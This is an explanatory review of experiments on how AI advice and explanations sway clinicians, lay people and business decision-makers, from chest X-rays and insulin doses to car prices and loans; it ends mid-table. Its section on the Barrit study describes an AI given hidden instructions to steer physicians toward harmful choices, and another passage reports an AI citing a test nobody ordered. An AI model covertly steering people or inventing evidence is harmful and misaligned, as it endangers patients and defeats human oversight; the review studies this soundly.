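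The list's failure is more surprising because doctors routinely compare several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, and a list from an AI should encourage that habit. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that physicians stop thinking of other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete. In the small experiment by Palod and colleagues, arguments for and against an answer reduced overreliance, but a ranked list gives only arguments for each option. Radiologists followed a wrong first choice 63.3% of the time even when its justification was sound.

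These percentages come from few cases, and the cases differ between formats. The step-by-step version was wrong about only four of the 20 cases, so the 30.4% is based on 92 judgments. Some radiologists might have made the same mistake without help.

A more serious problem is that GPT-4 was not equally accurate in the three formats. It was right in 16 cases when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. When it gave a list, its first choice was right in 13 cases, although the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on the list in 16. If 90% of radiologists followed the one extra correct answer from step-by-step reasoning on a case they would otherwise have got wrong, their accuracy would rise by 4.5 points. That could account for more than half of the 7.2-point advantage over the single diagnosis. GPT-4 on its own was also more accurate than every group of radiologists,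 so some of them would have done better simply by deferring to it more.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this by analysing only cases in which the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy on these cases was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the single diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. The reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues reasonably object that this check excludes the cases where the format had the most room to matter, and that a separate analysis adjusting for the AI's correctness still favoured the reasoning. But accuracy of around 95% suggests that the AI was right in most of the remaining cases. If so, they provide little evidence about how radiologists handle its errors.

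GPT-4's stated reasoning can help a radiologist even if it isn't a true record of how the model reached its answer. The radiologist can compare a claim about a scan with the scan itself, and a false claim is a warning whether or not it influenced the model. A wrong diagnosis is harder to catch when the claims are true.

### Heat maps and text on chest X-rays

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), an earlier trial, tested whether clinicians notice when an explanation exposes a flaw in the AI. It surveyed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The trial ran in 13 American states from April 2022 to January 2023, according to The Hospitalist, before most people had used a chatbot that could read an X-ray. Each clinician read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays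 and laboratory results, and decided whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. About half saw heat maps alongside the AI's predictions.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, or 4.4 with heat maps. Jabbour and colleagues also built deliberately biased models, which lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. Healthcare Dive reports that this 2.2-point difference was not statistically significant.

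According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, when the question was about the heart and lungs. The clinicians had this evidence of the flaw on the screen and still followed the models' advice. One possible reason is that a heat map shows which parts of an image a model used but not what it concluded from them. A clinician who sees colour over a bone has to work out that the AI is using the wrong evidence, while a sentence such as "pneumonia, because the bones are thin" would make the mistake obvious.

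*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) found that text explanations were less safe than heat maps. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's finding alone, with a heat map, with text, or with both. The AI was right about 70% of the X-rays. The text came from a model trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so it hedged about as much as radiologists do.

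Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, which separates the quality of the explanation from that of the advice. Kayser and colleagues name the four possible combinations.

| | Explanation mostly correct | Explanation mostly incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Convincing | Confusing |
| **AI is wrong** | Misleading | Revealing |

An explanation for a wrong diagnosis can mislead because its content is good. In one case, the AI wrongly reported bleeding in the air sacs of the lungs, and radiologists rated its explanations highly. An explanation can accurately describe features on an X-ray even when the AI is wrong about their cause.

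When the AI was wrong, clinicians who saw text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Compared with no explanation, text had its clearest effect in the misleading cases, where it made clinicians 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong finding. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, clinicians with text were 6.6 points more accurate than those with heat maps. Overall, clinicians with text agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time, compared with 63.8% in the other conditions. Text made them more likely to agree whether the AI was right or wrong, as it had in the study of lay people and moles.

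The heat maps helped only when their quality matched that of the advice, because a poor map made people doubt a wrong finding. When the two didn't match, people were 4.9 points less accurate than without an explanation. When explanations matched the advice in quality, people were most accurate with heat maps and text together, scoring 7.1 points higher than with text alone. But averaged over all the cases, none of the four conditions did significantly better than the others.

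This seems to conflict with the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, where heat maps that revealed the AI's faults made little difference, but the tasks were different. Kayser and colleagues asked clinicians whether one finding was present and how useful the explanation was for judging the AI, so everyone had a reason to examine the explanation. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians were working out why a patient couldn't breathe, and also had symptoms and test results to consider. Clinicians who are busy with a diagnosis may only glance at a heat map.

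The participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. On average, they ranked text explanations first and heat maps last, below no explanation. They also thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same model had classified the images in both cases. Kayser and colleagues doubled the pay of the most accurate fifth of participants, but text explanations still misled people into relying too much on the AI.

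These clinicians were also more susceptible to text than the physicians who diagnosed skin diseases. The mix of doctors and students may explain some of the difference, but the tasks probably matter too. A misleading explanation can lead someone who reads X-rays reasonably well to abandon a correct judgment, but the physicians looking at rashes had few correct judgments to abandon. The skin study therefore doesn't establish that a medical degree protects people from a persuasive explanation.

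### Sensible doses with shuffled reasons

Clinicians can also receive sensible advice with reasons that make no sense. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, using a system that recommends insulin doses and lists the factors behind each dose, such as recent blood sugar readings and body weight. Eight clinicians, some junior and some more senior, chose doses using patients' records, and the researchers compared their choices with those of three specialists.

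The system helped when its explanations were normal. Across 40 cases, the clinicians' average error was 1.14 units of insulin without AI, 1.01 when they saw the recommended dose, and 0.89 when they also saw the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant on its own. Mostly junior clinicians, who had one to three years of experience, benefited. The senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed, but the explanations still made them more confident.

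For ten cases, He and colleagues then kept the recommended doses but, without warning the clinicians, shuffled the reasons so that each factor was paired with another factor's effect. Experts checked that none of the shuffled reasons could make sense, even for an unusual patient. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians.

The pattern resembles the word puzzle in which bad reasons spoiled the right answer "flowers", but with only eight people and ten cases, it can only hint at an effect. The results are also hard to interpret because He and colleagues combined accuracy and confidence into a single benefit score. A clinician who read a nonsensical explanation, became less sure and prescribed the same dose would score worse, even though doubt is a reasonable response to nonsense. Readers would need to see the change in dose separately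 to judge whether the shuffled reasons would have harmed patients.

### When explanations help clinicians catch errors

Clinicians are most likely to notice that an AI's diagnosis is wrong when its explanation contains a mistake that they can see and have a reason to look for. A heat map that highlights the wrong part of an image can reveal the error, at least when the clinician's task is to judge the AI. An explanation that describes the image correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from it tends to hide the error, especially when it is written as text. Clinicians also need enough knowledge to recognise what is wrong, and probably their own view to compare with the AI's.

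Explanations can also make specialists more accurate without any sign that they catch more of the AI's errors. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) compared 76 dermatologists' diagnoses with and without explanations of the AI's predictions. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to finding melanomas and clearing harmless moles, was 79.9% with the predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The dermatologists may have accepted more of the AI's good advice.

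Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations of medical images. Of the 33 that measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, with two positive results, two negative, one mixed and one null. In one of the negative studies, researchers selected cases the AI had got wrong, and clinicians followed the AI in 86% of them. Both positive results came from systems designed to make clinicians question the advice, rather than from ordinary explanations.

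The quality of this research is also uneven. The median study in the review had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but that further increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

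Almost all of these clinicians judged cases on a screen, where a mistake could harm nobody. Doctors might check an AI's reasons more carefully when they are responsible for a patient, or less carefully at the end of a long shift. They could also order another test or ask a colleague, which these experiments rarely allowed. Ud Din and colleagues found only one study that put explanations into live clinical work. In that study, 45 emergency physicians had an accurate AI with heat maps while they treated patients, and the physicians didn't change their diagnoses.

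## Can an AI told to mislead steer experienced doctors?

An AI told to mislead can steer experienced doctors, at least on cases where no patient is at risk. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave an AI hidden instructions to steer physicians towards harmful choices, and the physicians made those choices about half the time.

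The 225 physicians came from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines. All had expertise in neurocritical care, which is intensive care for people with severe brain injuries, strokes and similar emergencies. They talked to the AI while making a series of diagnosis and treatment decisions about anonymized cases from that field. Experts had agreed on which options were correct and which were harmful.

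Every physician used the same model under two sets of instructions without knowing it. The model steered them towards the correct options under one set and towards the harmful options under the other. Barrit and colleagues call these two versions the aligned and the adversarial AI, and compared 2,485 decisions that the instructions had targeted.

| Share of targeted decisions | Aligned AI | Adversarial AI |
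|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 83% | 25% |
| **Harmful** | 2% | 49% |
| **Neither** | 15% | 26% |

After adjustment, harmful decisions rose by 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). Correct decisions fell by more, 58 points, because the adversarial AI also led some physicians to choose options that were neither correct nor the harmful one it promoted.

With the adversarial AI, 190 of the 225 physicians made at least one harmful decision, compared with 21 with the aligned AI. Each physician faced about 11 targeted decisions, or five or six under each set of instructions if they were evenly split. If every physician had the same 49% chance of a harmful choice each time, only about six would have avoided one with the adversarial AI, but 35 did. Some physicians may have been much harder to steer than others, or harmful decisions may have clustered, with a wrong diagnosis early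 in a case leading to the wrong treatment later.

Experience doesn't seem to have set the 35 apart, since Barrit and colleagues found "no clear protection" associated with it. But they compared more and less experienced physicians who all knew the field, so the comparison can't show whether these physicians resisted better than medical students or lay people would have.

### Few physicians noticed

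Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 reported something odd, though some may have noticed it only afterwards. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

One reason may be that AI systems often make innocent mistakes, so a physician who catches a strange suggestion can treat it as an ordinary error, correct it, and keep trusting the rest of the conversation. Lay people also seem to miss this kind of steering. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with an AI adviser. When the adviser secretly promoted a worse option, 76% to 87% still called it helpful.

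Barrit and colleagues conclude that expertise and the authority to make the final decision are not enough to make conversational AI safe in medicine. Their results support this for an AI with harmful instructions, but provide less evidence about how much of the damage came from the AI's explanations.

### Reasons, omissions and framing

An AI in conversation can do more than give reasons. If the harmful option is to delay a scan, the AI could give a false reason for waiting, leave out the one test result that is a reason to hurry, or dwell on the risks of moving the patient. The physicians' decisions reflect the combined effect of everything the AI told them, and no group received the same wrong advice without reasons.

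In the experiments on headlines and moles, wrong advice without an explanation did about 70% as much damage as wrong advice with one. If the same were true here, the bare advice would account for about 33 of the 47 points, and everything else the AI wrote for about 14. This is only a guess, because those experiments tested lay people. A specialist might immediately reject a dangerous recommendation but accept it after a long discussion, in which case the conversation would matter far more. To find out, researchers could give one group of physicians a bare harmful recommendation, a second the same recommendation with a fixed written reason, and a third a conversation.

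The choice of baseline also makes the effect look larger. The 2% rate of harmful decisions comes from physicians whose AI steered them towards answers experts had already agreed on, which no real system could do. Physicians working alone would probably have made more harmful decisions, so the adversarial AI probably raised the rate by less than 47 points compared with no AI. The biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' trial likewise did less damage compared with no AI than compared with an ordinary model.

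### A test that nobody had ordered

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a case from a smaller trial by Qazi and colleagues in Lahore, Pakistan, in which an AI gave a false reason for a diagnosis. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI instead suggested ALS and cited an electromyogram (a recording of electrical activity in the muscles) that the physicians had never received.

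The trial involved 44 physicians, all of whom had first completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to judge an AI's output. They then diagnosed six written cases each, with an AI offering suggestions. Half of them received accurate suggestions for every case. For the others, the researchers put deliberate errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

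If the whole gap of 11.6 points came from the three flawed cases, the physicians scored about 23 points lower on each of those. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger. The scores grade a physician's reasoning as well as the answer, so they can't be compared directly with Barrit and colleagues' rate of harmful decisions. But a physician could have checked the reason that cited an electromyogram just by looking for the test in the case, and training in AI did not prevent planted errors from lowering scores. Everyone took the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

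### Wrong labels with no reasons

Physicians can also follow wrong AI advice that comes with no explanation, even when their patients' results contradict it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments in which a total of 223 physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an experimental drug. An AI had supposedly classified each of 60 fictional patients as highly sensitive or less sensitive to the drug. The physician saw only this label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

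The labels didn't help predict which patients would benefit from the drug, because both groups responded in the same way. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

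| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Working drug: share treated** | 89.3% | 55.7% |
| **Working drug: rated effectiveness** | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| **Useless drug: share treated** | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| **Useless drug: rated effectiveness** | 67.6 | 47.2 |

When the drug worked, the average physician withheld it from about 13 of the 30 patients labeled "less sensitive" but only three of the others. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the false label led to about five fewer recoveries per physician.

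Vinas and colleagues conclude that the physicians failed to learn from the evidence, but the evidence in the first experiment was partly misleading. The physicians gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. The AI would have seemed right to anyone who looked only at recoveries. A physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other to see that the drug worked equally well for both.

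The second experiment reflects worse on the physicians, because recovery depended on neither the label nor the drug. The average physician left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and around 13 of them would have recovered anyway. Physicians also rated the same drug about 20 points lower for "less sensitive" patients than for "highly sensitive" ones. Misunderstanding the rating scale wouldn't explain that gap, though some physicians may have misunderstood it. Ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which matches the percentage of treated patients who recovered, not the difference the drug made.

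Any official-looking label might have influenced the physicians as much as the AI's labels did. In an earlier version of the experiment, anonymous internet users saw similar labels that the researchers did not attribute to an AI, and the results followed the same pattern. The physicians' opinions of the AI's reliability and of AI in general also had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

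This study is a limited test of medical judgment. The participants were recruited from an online platform and said they were doctors, and because the disease was invented, they couldn't use their medical knowledge. The study tested whether they could learn from outcomes rather than recognize a bad argument.

### Research with false claims

Misleading reasons can also be presented as scientific evidence. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in which 20 emergency medicine and trauma surgery physicians from four German hospitals each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and the rest made deliberately false claims backed by plausible explanations.

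The physicians said they would act on the true abstracts in 31 of 40 ratings (78%) and on the false ones in 23 of 40 (58%). That 20-point gap isn't trivial, though Yesil writes that they fell for false abstracts almost as often as they accepted true ones. Physicians were 1.35 times as likely to act on a true abstract as on a false one, but the study is too small to measure the difference well. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.98 to 1.85, so they may have been unable to tell the two apart or moderately good at it.

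The physicians gave higher ratings for accuracy, precision and structure, but not for grammar, to abstracts they would act on. Yesil infers that they decided to act because the abstracts seemed persuasive, but they could also have rated the abstracts higher because they believed the claims.

Yesil also calls the study a trial, but its title, as given in JMIR Medical Informatics' *AI Language Models in Health Care*, describes it as a vignette study, meaning participants said what they would do in written scenarios. A hospital physician could look for the full paper before changing a treatment, but may not have time in an emergency.

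### Why other physicians seemed harder to mislead

These results are hard to reconcile with the skin disease study, in which wrong advice barely changed physicians' accuracy. Xu attributed this to the physicians' ability to check the AI against their own judgment, but the neurocritical care specialists could do that too, and it protected them much less.

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. The skin study measured accuracy, which was already very low and would not change if a physician switched from one wrong diagnosis to another. Barrit and colleagues counted how often physicians chose the specific harmful option the AI promoted, so their measure would include a switch to that option from another wrong one. Physicians in the skin study may have been easier to mislead than their scores suggest.

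Case difficulty alone does not explain the contrast. People tend to defer to an AI when they can't judge a question themselves, as the trust ratings for hard exam questions suggested. On that basis, physicians choosing among 445 skin diseases should have been easier to mislead than specialists working in their own field. Treatment decisions in intensive care might still be easier to sway with a persuasive argument, if several options are defensible and each has real risks.

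Intent probably matters, but doctors can be misled without it. An AI told to deceive can make the strongest available case for a harmful choice, whereas the explanation for an unintentional mistake sometimes contains the error that reveals it. But physicians can see only the text, not the intent behind it. In Vinas and colleagues' experiments, worthless labels changed treatment by 34 and 42 points without any supporting argument. A direct test of intent would take a mistake that a model made by itself and compare the model's ordinary explanation with one written to deceive.

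Conversation may be the more important difference. The skin physicians saw a fixed explanation, which can't respond to an objection. In the experiment on assistants that were consistently wrong, conversations with LLMs persuaded people more than fixed hints did. A conversation can also reveal what the physician is thinking. Bihorac describes a trial with 70 American physicians in which an AI sometimes saw the physician's three possible diagnoses before giving its own. When it did, its answer included all three in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it went first. This was an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, and nobody had told the AI to mislead, but an AI with harmful instructions could use the same information to address a physician's doubts. None of the studies compares a deceptive conversation with the same arguments in fixed text, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

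The AI's error rate might also matter, because frequent errors should make users suspicious. The AI in the skin study was right about 80% of the time. The adversarial AI pushed for a harmful option at every targeted decision, yet only two physicians suspected it was steering them. Each physician also used the aligned AI, and those who used it first may have carried their trust over to the adversarial one.

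The AI's frequent errors limit how far the 49% figure applies to hospitals. The figure estimates how often physicians make a harmful choice when an AI promotes one, not how often they make one with the systems they normally use.

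## What do mistaken explanations do to business and everyday decisions?

In business and everyday decisions, explanations usually make people follow an AI's advice more often, but they seldom help people notice when the advice is wrong. The harm is smaller than in the medical experiments and sometimes hard to detect. Little depended on many of these decisions, such as judging the price of a car the participant wasn't going to buy or naming a building's style for a few pence. But business decisions can matter a great deal, and two of the experiments involved real loans and real applicants for funding.

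Business was also one of the two fields in which Fan and colleagues' participants trusted wrong exam answers more than right ones.

### Judging the price of a used car

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, which studied 240 people in Germany and Austria. All had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings from a German sales website were reasonable or too high, using the photographs and specifications provided. Everyone saw GPT-5.1's verdict, which was correct for 75% of the cars, and half also saw a short written explanation. Three car experts had decided the correct answers without seeing the AI's verdicts.

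| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice followed** | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| **Wrong advice rejected** | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The rise in the first row is unlikely to be chance, but the fall in the second easily could be. On these figures, explanations helped overall, and they would do net harm only if following wrong advice were about six times as harmful as rejecting right advice. That ratio is rough because, given the margin of error, people who saw explanations might reject anywhere from about 32% to 44% of wrong advice. At 32%, the ratio would drop below two.

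Explanations could improve accuracy because people rejected so much good advice. They overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, and in about two thirds of those the AI was right. Accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 66.9% across the groups, whereas accepting all the advice would have given every group 75%. If the participants had been better judges of cars than the AI, the same push towards its advice would have lowered their accuracy.

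The study suggests that the explanations didn't expose errors because they described how the AI assessed the car without adding evidence about the car itself. Marusich and colleagues likewise found that explanations increased reliance without making people noticeably more accurate. In the maze experiments covered in the next section, however, an explanation could make the answer easy to check.

The car study also tested whether people are reassured when an AI's partial verdicts agree. Half of the participants saw GPT-5.1's verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone, as well as its overall verdict. The researchers chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two partial verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no indication that the AI was right, but it still influenced people.

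| | Overall verdict only | Partial verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Partial verdicts agree: right advice followed** | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| **Partial verdicts agree: wrong advice rejected** | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **Partial verdicts differ: right advice followed** | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| **Partial verdicts differ: wrong advice rejected** | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Two matching partial verdicts look like independent evidence, but both came from the same model and could share the same mistakes. Seeing them made people less likely to reject wrong advice, even though the screen reported the AI's output accurately. The size of this effect is uncertain, because only eight of the listings with matching partial verdicts came with wrong advice. When the partial verdicts differed, people didn't treat the conflict as a warning. The interface never told them what a disagreement might mean, and disagreements had no meaning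 in this experiment.

Participants received a fixed £2.50 however well they did. A real car buyer can lose far more than that by overpaying, and can also inspect the car or ask a mechanic.

### Switching from a right answer to a wrong one

Participants in the German study saw the advice from the start, so the study can't show how many of them began with the right answer and gave it up because of the AI's advice. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, *Decision Support Systems*, June 2026) counted those cases. The researchers asked 200 people online whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half saw only the AI's answer. The rest also saw a weighted list showing how strongly each fact about the car had pushed the AI towards its answer. The model was 98% accurate in testing, so the researchers tampered with some of its input data until it was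 wrong about half of the cars they used.

On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 0.995 times (the paper calls this a "negative consultation") and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.600 times (a "positive consultation"). The average participant therefore got about 0.4 fewer of the 12 cars right after consulting the AI. This is not surprising, since an AI that is right half the time on a question with two possible answers is no better than guessing. Still, 53% of participants never switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

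Matschak and colleagues asked participants after the task how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how responsible they considered it for the outcome, to find out how explanations might cause harmful switches. The researchers then estimated how these answers were related. Each figure below is the change in the second item, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the first.

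| Connection | Size |
|---|---|
| **Explanation → AI seems transparent** | 0.192 |
| **AI seems transparent → trust in its competence** | 0.796 |
| **AI seems transparent → AI held responsible** | 0.664 |
| **Trust in its competence → harmful switches** | 0.265 |
| **AI held responsible → harmful switches** | 0.327 |
| **AI seems transparent → harmful switches, directly** | −0.255 |

Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives 0.211 through trust (0.796 × 0.265) and 0.217 through responsibility (0.664 × 0.327). The direct connection between perceived transparency and harmful switches is negative, which suggests that some people used their understanding of the AI to resist its mistakes. Adding all three gives 0.173, so people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful switches overall. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to think the AI is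 competent and to feel less responsible for the result, and that these effects outweigh the benefit of understanding the AI.

This account is plausible, but the experiment firmly supports only its first step. It randomly assigned who saw an explanation, but not who found the AI transparent, trusted it or held it responsible. People who followed the AI on most of the cars might afterwards have rated it as competent, or held it responsible, to justify following it.

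The explanations themselves also had a small effect. Multiplying 0.192 by 0.173 gives 0.033 standard deviations, or about one extra harmful switch for every 11 people who saw explanations. Comparing the two groups directly, using the correlations in the paper, suggests about 0.3 extra harmful switches per person, but that difference could be due to chance.

Matschak and colleagues emphasise that neither trust nor responsibility had a significant effect on helpful switches. But the overall connection between transparency and helpful switches was 0.174, almost the same as for harmful ones. People who found the AI transparent seem to have changed their answers more often, whether the change helped or hurt.

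The researchers describe the task as low-stakes. Nobody bought or sold a car, and participants never learned whether their answers were right. Matschak and colleagues think people make less effort to check advice when their decisions have little consequence for them. If so, the shift in responsibility might be weaker for an employee who has to defend a valuation to a manager, but the study didn't test that.

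### Turning down promising ideas

Mistakes had more serious consequences for the people who entered a competition run by MIT Solve, a platform that supports social ventures. Its annual challenges offer up to $1 million in funding. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, studied the first round of its 2024 challenge on global health equity, in which screeners decide which submissions are good enough to go further. The 228 screeners included 72 experts connected with MIT Solve as employees, sponsors or reviewers, and 156 people from the wider community. They judged 48 real submissions under three conditions:

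- without AI
- with a bare recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the submission
- with the same kind of recommendation and a written rationale

Each screener worked under two of the three conditions, chosen at random. Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a submission with the AI's help than when working alone.

The effect of the rationale depended on the grounds for rejection. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a submission on objective criteria, which screeners could check against facts in the application, adding a rationale made no significant difference. When the criteria called for personal judgment, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. The pattern was similar for experts and community screeners, so familiarity with the programme gave no clear protection.

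The contrast is likely due in part to how easily screeners can check the AI's claims. A screener can look up whether an application includes a required fact, but has nothing to look up when the AI argues that an idea isn't good enough. Records of mouse clicks fit this explanation, since screeners who engaged more with the AI's objective grounds for rejection were more likely to override it, especially when the AI gave a rationale. That doesn't prove that close reading exposed the errors, because screeners who already disagreed may have clicked more to find support for their view.

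Adding rationales to the AI's recommendations did not improve screeners' decisions in either version of this research, but the versions differ on whether AI with rationales is better than no AI. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference version covering 3,002 decisions, Lane and colleagues report that screeners made better decisions with either form of AI help than without it, and that the rationales added nothing to the benefit of bare recommendations. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a newer version found that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not.

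Wright also quotes the newer paper as finding that rationales led screeners to follow the AI's rejections, "substantially increasing false negatives". A false negative here is a submission that the screener rejected but an expert panel would have advanced. Wright gives no error rates for the three conditions, so the size of the increase is unclear.

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the research, reports that screeners agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time, with or without rationales. Screeners who worked without the AI reached the same verdict as it did 54% of the time. Most of the AI's influence therefore came from the recommendation alone, as in the experiments on headlines and moles. If rationales hardly changed overall agreement, they must have mainly affected which recommendations people followed.

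Okoone reports that the rationales also reduced the opposite error, in which screeners advance submissions that the panel would have rejected. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. In a first round, a weak submission that advances takes up some of a later reviewer's time, but that reviewer can still reject it. A strong submission that screeners reject is out of the competition. Rationales that make screeners more likely to reject therefore seem a bad fit for this task, though they might suit fraud checks, where wrongly clearing a case can be the worse mistake.

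Unlike a biopsy result, the panel's view doesn't establish the correct answer. Four experts set the standard, according to Okoone, and nobody can know which rejected ideas would have worked. Lane and colleagues also found signs that rationales may lead screeners to reject promising but unconventional ideas, and a panel's judgment is probably least certain on those ideas.

Screeners lost nothing by wrongly rejecting a submission, although the applicant could lose a chance at funding. Each submission received about 63 of the 3,002 decisions, so one screener's mistake would have had little effect unless many others made it too. An AI that gives every screener the same persuasive reason could lead many of them to make the same mistake.

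### Lenders who skip the explanation

An explanation can protect people from bad advice only if they read it. In Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender, using an AI's predictions of which borrowers would fail to repay. In the main experiment, as described in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, they allocated a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers, one classed by the AI as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could choose whether to see the AI's prediction, and many could also choose whether to see an explanation of it.

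About 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% of those offered an explanation wanted it. Chan paid some participants a larger bonus if the loan was repaid, which gave them the same interest as the lender, and paid others a bonus that didn't favour either borrower. Those whose pay depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction but less likely to look at the explanation, especially if they knew that it might involve race or gender. In a version of the experiment that drew attention to checks on fairness, this group was about 10 percentage points more likely than the others to skip the explanation.

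When an explanation revealed that the AI had penalised a borrower for being female or not white, participants were more likely to override the recommendation, even though following it offered the best chance of repayment. Participants paid for repayment could avoid that conflict by not finding out why the AI made its recommendation, which Chan calls willful ignorance. The gap between the two pay schemes almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones, so these participants don't seem to have disliked explanations in general.

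None of the explanations in this experiment was misleading, but skipping an honest explanation can leave someone with the same false belief as reading a deceptive one. The law students who saw a bail model's rules with race and gender left out thought the model was acceptable. A loan officer who doesn't open the explanation can go on thinking the same about a lending model.

A second experiment found that people also undervalue explanations when fairness isn't at issue. Participants considered a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay for an explanation of whether the employment gap was the reason. Then they learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

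This news should have made the explanation more valuable. If the gap was the reason for the label, the AI had probably mistaken a student for someone who had lost a job, and the loan was safer than it looked. Otherwise, the AI had some other reason for concern and the warning still stood. Participants needed the explanation to tell which was true. Yet the amount they offered to pay for it fell by 25.6%, perhaps because they felt they now knew all they needed to know about the gap. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when the experimenters led them through the reasoning.

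The result helps explain why users can miss a mistaken reason even when they know enough to expose it. They have to notice that a private fact is relevant to the AI's stated reason, and many participants didn't notice this without help.

The main experiment had unusually high stakes for this field, since $10,000 could make a large difference to someone without a job. But the borrowers bore most of the consequences, while the loan officers could lose only a bonus. Chan changed what the bonus rewarded but didn't test the effect of raising the stakes overall. Still, paying people for good outcomes evidently doesn't ensure that they examine the AI's reasons, and it can give them a motive to avoid doing so.

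### After the AI is taken away

A wrong explanation for correct advice may do no visible harm at first, because the user still gives the right answer. It could do harm later, if the user has learned the wrong reason and has to work without the AI. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't be Fooled* by having people distinguish Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture, a task few people know well.

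The 160 participants first read a description of each style and classified six photographs of buildings on their own. Four groups of 40 then classified 12 more. One group had no AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4o that was always right, either alone, with a correct explanation, or with an incorrect one. The incorrect explanations pointed to features of the wrong style, for example justifying the label "Art Nouveau" with features typical of Art Deco. Finally, everyone classified six new photographs without help and described the three styles in their own words. An LLM scored these descriptions for correctness.

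| | No AI | Advice only | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
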